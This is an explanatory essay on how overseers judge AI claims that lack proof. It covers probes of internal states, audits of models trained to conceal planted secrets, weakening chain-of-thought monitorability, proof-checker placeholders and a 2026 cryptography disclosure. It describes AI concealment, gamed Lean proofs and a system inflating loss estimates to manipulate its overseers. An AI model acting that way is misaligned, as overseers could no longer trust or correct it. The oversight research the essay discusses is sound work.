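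Lucky guesses raise a model's score on yes-or-no judgements much more than on critiques, so an overseer has to correct for them when measuring the gap between the two. Suppose a model calls 80 of 100 flawed summaries flawed, but also 20 of 100 sound ones. If it also says "flawed" for 20% of the flawed summaries in which it notices nothing, it noticed something in about 75 of them, since 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 80. If it names a real flaw in 50, the gap is about 25 summaries rather than 30.

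Such a gap has several possible causes. The model may know where the flaw is but describe it badly, or it may be responding to a general impression, such as a clumsy style that often goes with mistakes. The overseer can tell these apart by asking the model to mark the faulty sentence without explaining it. If the model marks the right sentence in most of the 25 cases, it knows where the flaw is. If it does no better than chance, its judgment of "flawed" was probably only an impression, and the overseer should treat it like any other belief with no recorded grounds.

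### What a probe of internal states shows

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers. The Volvo example uses a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the model has worked it out. After a model reads "91", its internal state contains the digits 9 and 1 in some form. A large enough probe could use them to divide by 7 and correctly classify 91 as composite, even if the model had never done that arithmetic. Researchers often keep probes linear to limit how much the probes can compute themselves. They can also train the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If that probe does equally well, the original probe's success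 is no evidence that the model learned anything.

A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. An overseer can test whether the model uses it by changing the model's internal state. If a probe reads "diamond present" from certain numbers in that state, the overseer shifts those numbers until the probe reads "diamond absent", then runs the rest of the model. If the model now predicts an empty stand, it probably relies on that information. If the prediction doesn't change, the model may not use the information, or may have a second copy elsewhere. A model can also use information without believing it. For example, after reading a novel in which the butler lies about a murder, it has to use the lie to predict what the detective will say.

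A probe has the same difficulty as the reporter in the vault. If people supply the labels, "this is true" and "people think this is true" fit the training data equally well. Without labels, a probing method can pick up whichever feature is most prominent, as in the tests by Canavan and colleagues. The best safeguard is to test the probe on cases where the overseer knows the truth but most people would believe something else, although this can't cover errors that everyone shares.

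Even an accurate probe raises many false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose a system makes 10,000 statements, knows that 100 of them are false, and makes the other 9,900 honestly. A probe that is right 95% of the time on both groups catches 95 of the falsehoods but also flags 495 honest statements, so only about one flag in six is correct. A flag is therefore a good reason to examine a statement, but is weak evidence for rejecting it.

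### Auditing models with a planted secret

Overseers can practice auditing on models in which they have planted hidden knowledge. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides three families of such models. One has a secret keyword, such as "gold", another knows the user's gender, and the third follows a hidden instruction that the researchers encoded in the prompt. The researchers trained all of the models to conceal their secrets when asked directly. Many of the study's auditing techniques, some of which examine the models' internal states, substantially improved an auditor's chances of finding the secret.

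The result is encouraging, but how much a success counts depends on how easy the secret is to guess. An auditor who guesses the user's gender at random is right half the time, and would get at least 15 out of 20 right about 2% of the time. Finding a hidden keyword even once is impressive, because it could be almost any noun. The rehearsal should also include models with no secret, because an auditor who expects to find something may always report something. If the auditor reports a hidden keyword in 9 of 10 models that have one and in 6 of 10 that don't, the technique is much less useful than the first figure suggests.

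The larger uncertainty is whether planted secrets resemble real ones. Researchers plant a secret late in training and then train the model to deny it, which may make the secret easier to find than knowledge the model picked up from billions of pages. The auditor in these tests also knows roughly what kind of secret to look for. Unlike an extractor in cryptography, none of these techniques has been proven to find a secret whenever there is one. An audit that finds nothing therefore needs a measured detection rate, as a search for security holes does.

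### Answers without written reasoning

Written reasoning used to make some of this auditing easier. If a model could solve hard problems only by writing out the steps, an overseer could read those steps. Models now depend less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

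The change that matters most for unwitnessed claims is that newer models can solve longer problems without written steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the same tests was about six minutes.

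*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, again without written reasoning, is probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that this figure might pass seven minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks, and the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour.

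Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps, because this ability comes with general progress. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that it improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link between this ability and text prediction.

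A system may give a true answer and have no honest derivation to show, because it never wrote one. If the overseer asks how it got the answer, the system can only reconstruct the steps or make them up. A reconstruction that is a valid proof still establishes the answer. If the written reasoning omits a fact, that is only weak evidence that the system doesn't know it. A model that never mentions a tampered camera may have worked out the tampering without writing about it, or earlier training may have penalised such remarks.

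An overseer can measure how much a missing proof should count against an answer. Suppose the system answers 200 problems immediately, without written steps, and gets 130 right. The answers are three-digit numbers, so few of these are likely to be lucky guesses. The overseer then asks for a proof of each answer, and the system gives a valid one for 100 of the 130. The 70 wrong answers have no valid proofs, so 100 answers are left unproved, and 30 of them are right. On similar problems, then, an answer given without steps has a 65% chance of being right before the overseer asks for a proof. This falls to 30% if the system can't give a valid one.

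## Deciding whether to act on a claim that cannot be shown

An overseer who has run every available check may still have little more than the system's word for a claim. Philosophers of mathematics have argued since the 1970s about whether anyone's word can replace a proof. Their arguments help the overseer judge how much to trust the claim, and the overseer must then decide whether that is enough to act on it.

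### "Simon says"

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. As *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* summarizes the story, Simon proves many important results but states others without proof. His prestige is so great that the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a form of proof.

Tymoczko was writing about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to more than a thousand cases and used a computer to check them. Nobody could do those calculations by hand in a lifetime. Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accept the theorem rely on an authority, just as the Martians do. Unlike the Martians' authority, a computer can be a warranted one, because people have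 evidence that the machine and its program work. This evidence comes from experience, so he concluded that mathematics now rested partly on experiment.

Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, describe three replies:

- Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A proof that nobody can follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense, though people may reasonably doubt that it is correct.
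- Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that calculation always has an empirical side, even on paper, so the computer had changed nothing important.
- Dag Prawitz agreed that anyone who relies on such a computation knows the theorem partly through experience. But he added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a mathematician's.

Early audiences disagreed about this too. Appel recalled a talk in Berkeley where people over 40 couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct.

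Under Teller's distinction, a model that outputs a long formal proof has supplied a proof, however hard it is to read, but a model that outputs only "true" is in Simon's position. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the four-colour theorem has had a complete formal proof since 2005, so a sceptic now has to trust only a small checking program. The overseer still has to check what a proof assumes. In one audit, 19 of 44 model-written proofs that had compiled in the proof assistant Lean contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, which exposes the placeholder.

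Models also guess answers to hard mathematical questions without anything like a proof. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that such guesses will enter the literature and calls for standard procedures for citing them. Without clear labels, people could build on guesses without realising it. If an argument relies on 20 independent guesses, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 36%.

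### Why mathematicians reject proofs by random testing

In 1997, the philosopher Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs. His main example was a method that uses DNA to look for a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. A researcher mixes many copies of short strands that represent the points and links, and these join into longer strands. The researcher keeps only those with the right length that contain every point. Any strand that remains spells out a route, which is a witness. If none remains, there is almost certainly no route.

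Mathematicians wouldn't accept that second result as a theorem, yet they accept long proofs with skipped steps, which may well be more likely to contain an error. In *Response to "What Is the Goal of Proof?"*, Fallis (2002) reports that he had looked for an aim that would explain this choice and concluded there may not be one.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert becomes convinced just by considering its steps. A probabilistic proof isn't transferable, because the reader also has to know that the random choices were really random.

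Suppose an article states that 652,969,351 is prime and lists 50 bases that passed Rabin's test. The number is composite, but about a quarter of its bases pass, so the author could have found 50 of them in about 200 attempts. A reader can repeat all 50 calculations and find them correct without learning whether the author left out bases that failed, since the list would look much the same if the number were prime.

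Jackson (2009) disputes this in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, arguing that such arguments meet any suitable definition of transferability. Readers of the article could pick 50 bases of their own and would then not need to trust the author, but they would be convinced by their own test rather than by the published list. This makes little difference for primality, since the test takes a moment. It matters a great deal when only one person ever had access to the system that answered the questions.

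Easwaran also distinguishes probabilistic proofs from evidence that makes a claim very probable but would be the same if the claim were false. A ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets has a 99.9999% chance of losing, but its holder would have exactly the same evidence if it were the winning ticket. In contrast, a primality test that reports a number as prime would almost certainly have given a different result if the number were composite. A system that calls every large number composite provides only the lottery kind of evidence, because it would give the same answer for a prime. An overseer should therefore ask what the system would have reported if the claim were false.

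### What a third party has to take on trust

Suppose an overseer plays 20 rounds of the network game in private, and the system answers correctly every time, which a bluffing system would do only about once in a million attempts. The company's board, which has to decide, sees only a list of 20 questions and answers, so it has to trust that the overseer tossed the coins fairly, kept them secret from the system and reported every attempt. If the test had only five rounds, an overseer who badly wanted the claim to be true could get a perfect record from a bluffing system by repeating the test about 32 times.

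If the system is still available, the board can have someone else repeat the check. For protocols in which the system may see the challenge, such as Schnorr's, the board can also help to choose it. In the small version with challenges from 0 to 10, the overseer and a board member each write down a number and seal it before the system sends its first message. They then open both envelopes, add the numbers and take the remainder on division by 11. If they wrote 4 and 9, the challenge is 2. The challenge is random if either of them picked at random, so the board member doesn't have to trust the overseer's choice. (The Fiat–Shamir method needs no live questioner at all.)

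### When unexplained judgement deserves belief

In January 1913, Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about 120 results with almost no proofs. Hardy recognised some and proved others, with more trouble than he had expected. A few were unlike anything he had seen, and he later wrote that they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. But in his reply to Ramanujan he asked for proofs, because the value of the most important results depended on them.

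Some of Ramanujan's results about primes were false. He believed that his formula for the number of primes below x had an error that stayed small however large x became. The formula was essentially one that Bernhard Riemann had published in 1859. Its error is less than 1 at 1,000 and 29 at a million, but 1,828 at 10 billion, and it has no upper limit. Anyone testing the formula by hand in 1913 would have found it almost perfect.

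Hardy didn't treat Ramanujan's unproved results as theorems, but he did arrange for him to come to Cambridge. The effort and expense were small compared with what the work would be worth if even part of it was right.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the situation contains regular cues to the right answer and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions. They also warned that a feeling of confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, and that experts often fail to notice where their skill ends.

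Ramanujan's record fits this well. For many of his identities, he could calculate both sides to several decimal places and see at once whether they agreed. With primes, his feedback came from small numbers and was misleading.

An overseer can apply the same conditions to an AI system.

**Are there regular cues?** Soil, plants and road markings differ between regions, so a photograph of a country road probably contains enough information to show where it was taken. It is much less clear that a research proposal contains reliable signs of whether the project will succeed. The experts in TASTE agreed barely more often than chance before discussing the proposals.

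How much trust an AI system's hunch deserves depends partly on what its training rewarded. AI systems get far more practice than any person, but not always at telling true from false. Their initial training gives fast, clear feedback on how well they predict text, which teaches them what people write, whether or not it is true. Training against a proof checker rewards valid proofs, while training on reviewers' approval rewards whatever reviewers like. A system's hunches may therefore deserve more trust in formal mathematics than in business strategy.

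The overseer can find where the skill ends by changing one feature of the questions at a time. Suppose a system correctly identifies where 90% of summer photographs, 86% of winter photographs and 35% of aerial photographs were taken. An overseer who had tested it only on summer photographs would trust it too much on aerial ones.

Few human experts have had thousands of their judgements scored, so these conditions often have to replace a track record. An overseer can usually measure an AI system's track record directly, so the conditions help mainly with claims that nobody can settle, where the overseer has to judge whether that record is likely to hold.

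### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a system reports that a batch of medicine is contaminated but can't explain how it can tell. Replacing the batch is a loss of 1, and giving patients a contaminated batch is a loss of 50. If the claim has probability p, the average loss from ignoring it is 50p, so the hospital should replace the batch whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%, even if it thinks the system is almost certainly wrong.

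This changes if the action can't be undone. Suppose the medicine is scarce, and destroying a good batch does a further 25 units of harm. Destroying the batch now does 1 + 25(1 − p) units of harm on average, which is less than 50p only if p is above about 35%.

The hospital may also be able to lock the batch away for a few days, at a cost of 2, while a laboratory tests it. If the test is reliable, the hospital destroys the batch only if it is contaminated, so the average cost is 2 + p.

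| Probability that the claim is true | Ignore it | Destroy the batch now | Lock it away and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 25.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 23.5 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The temporary measure is best for every probability between about 4% and 92%. Within that range, the hospital can act without knowing how reliable the system is, as long as it can reverse the measure and has a test that settles the question.

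Low thresholds also make an overseer easy to exploit. If only one in 200 of a system's warnings is true, acting on 200 of them costs 200 and prevents a loss of 50. A system that supplies the loss estimate can also lower the threshold itself, from 2% to 0.02% if it puts the loss at 5,000 instead of 50. The overseer should estimate the loss independently and consider whether a dishonest system would gain from the action.

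Suppose 10 in every 1,000 batches are contaminated, and the system warns about all 10 but also about 99 of the 990 good ones. A warning is then right in 10 cases out of 109, or about 9%. A second report can raise that probability, by an amount that depends on the report's source.

- If a second system has the same error rate and makes its mistakes independently, it also warns about roughly 10 of those 99 good batches. When both systems warn, they are right about half the time.
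- If the second system is a copy of the first, it warns about the same 99 good batches, and the probability stays at 9%.
- If it repeats half of the first system's false alarms, the probability is 17%.

So if the hospital can't test the scarce medicine, two independent warnings justify destroying it, but two warnings from copies of one model don't.

Rumours about encryption in November 2026 showed how one source can look like many. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), much of the early talk seems to have come from a misreading of one blogger, Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI labs were holding back major results. Labs did turn out to have unpublished findings, but the number of people repeating the rumour was not evidence of that.

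### The joint statement of 5 December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about those findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, but they didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which NIST adopted to withstand quantum computers.

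Two separate discoveries would be strong evidence, since two teams are unlikely to make the same subtle mistake. But the public knows about both from one text, which the companies wrote together after consulting the government. The text doesn't specify whether the teams found the same weakness. Without dates, outsiders also can't tell whether one team had already heard that the other had succeeded.

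Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed a discovery on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Its confirmation is close to independent if British mathematicians then checked the argument themselves, but only repeats the American assessment if they relied on that. Whitehouse's published remarks don't make clear which they did.

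The companies' own plans are better evidence of what they believe. They are moving up their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive, but they would have had to switch eventually, so the extra cost is only that of doing it early. A sincere belief can also be wrong, and OpenAI presumably believed in the three algebraic geometry manuscripts it withdrew in October.

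Everyone who has spoken publicly also has a stake in the matter. The companies benefit from showing what their models can do, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that they argued against restricting such research. In support, they cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* by Goldwasser (2026), a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs and co-founder of the cryptography company Duality Technologies. Her article defends testing cryptography in general and doesn't confirm the findings.

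The NSA has a history of deception, including the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. Soghoian (2026) asks in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet. But an agency that wanted to keep reading other people's messages would have little reason to invent a flaw that makes everyone switch to new standards, unless it could break those too.

Silence from independent experts is little evidence for or against a claim. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they talk.

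The companies very likely found a real weakness in something people use, because several governments and companies have been briefed and a false claim would probably come out. Outsiders know much less about how serious the weakness is. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some early reactions. Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than expected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been at a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can apply to a cipher long before anyone can read a message. These three reactions may not be independent. Knodel (2026) notes in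 *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break the systems that rely on it. Johnson reported on 6 December that neither the companies nor the US government had clarified this.

The assurance that there is no immediate threat has the weakest support. It is a claim that something doesn't exist, made by people with good reason to prevent a panic. The companies can judge what their own models can do, but they know less about their rivals, and they wrote that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

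### What to do about it

Most organisations don't have to resolve these doubts, because they need to replace their old cryptography anyway. Suppose replacing it early costs a company 1, and an attack before the planned switch would cost it 50. The company puts the chance of a real weakness at 90%, the chance that it affects its own systems at 50%, and the chance that someone exploits it before the planned switch at 10%. Multiplying these gives 4.5%, which is above the 2% threshold (1/50). A sceptic who puts the chance of a real weakness at only 50% still gets 2.5%.

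Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems down. If a hurried switch has a 10% chance of causing an outage that also costs 50, the average cost of acting rises from 1 to 6, and the threshold for acting rises from 2% to 12%. In that case, the same company should start now but take time to test each change.

The company can also make the switch easier to reverse. Many systems can use an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both. If someone later finds a flaw in the new one, the company is no worse off than before the switch. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends planning for further changes as part of the migration, because cryptography is developing faster than before.

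Waiting also has irreversible effects. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, and no upgrade can protect data they have already copied. Encryption for medical records and state secrets, which stay sensitive for decades, should therefore be upgraded first. Some people can act with almost no effort. Tsai quotes a report that four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the currency's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses within hours of the American warning.

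The companies could make their claim easier to believe without publishing the method. If the attack works in practice, an outsider could generate a new public key and ask the companies to find the private key. If the attack is too slow for that, they could demonstrate it on shorter keys, or give a zero-knowledge proof of a statement about it, as Google did with its quantum circuits. Any of these would probably reveal which algorithm is affected, and the companies may consider that too dangerous.

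They could also publish a hash of their write-up, to show later what they had found and when. However, a hash can reveal text that is easy to guess. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes a separate case involving Anthropic's research on post-quantum cryptography. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who had been at a briefing, posted a hash of the unpublished paper's title, and someone used AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing would have prevented this.

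A private review would disclose less to the public. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which has 21 named members from universities and companies, advises on how to disclose such discoveries. The public would still have to trust the reviewers' account, but reviewers with access to both arguments could report whether the companies found one weakness or two, and whether either team had known of the other's work.
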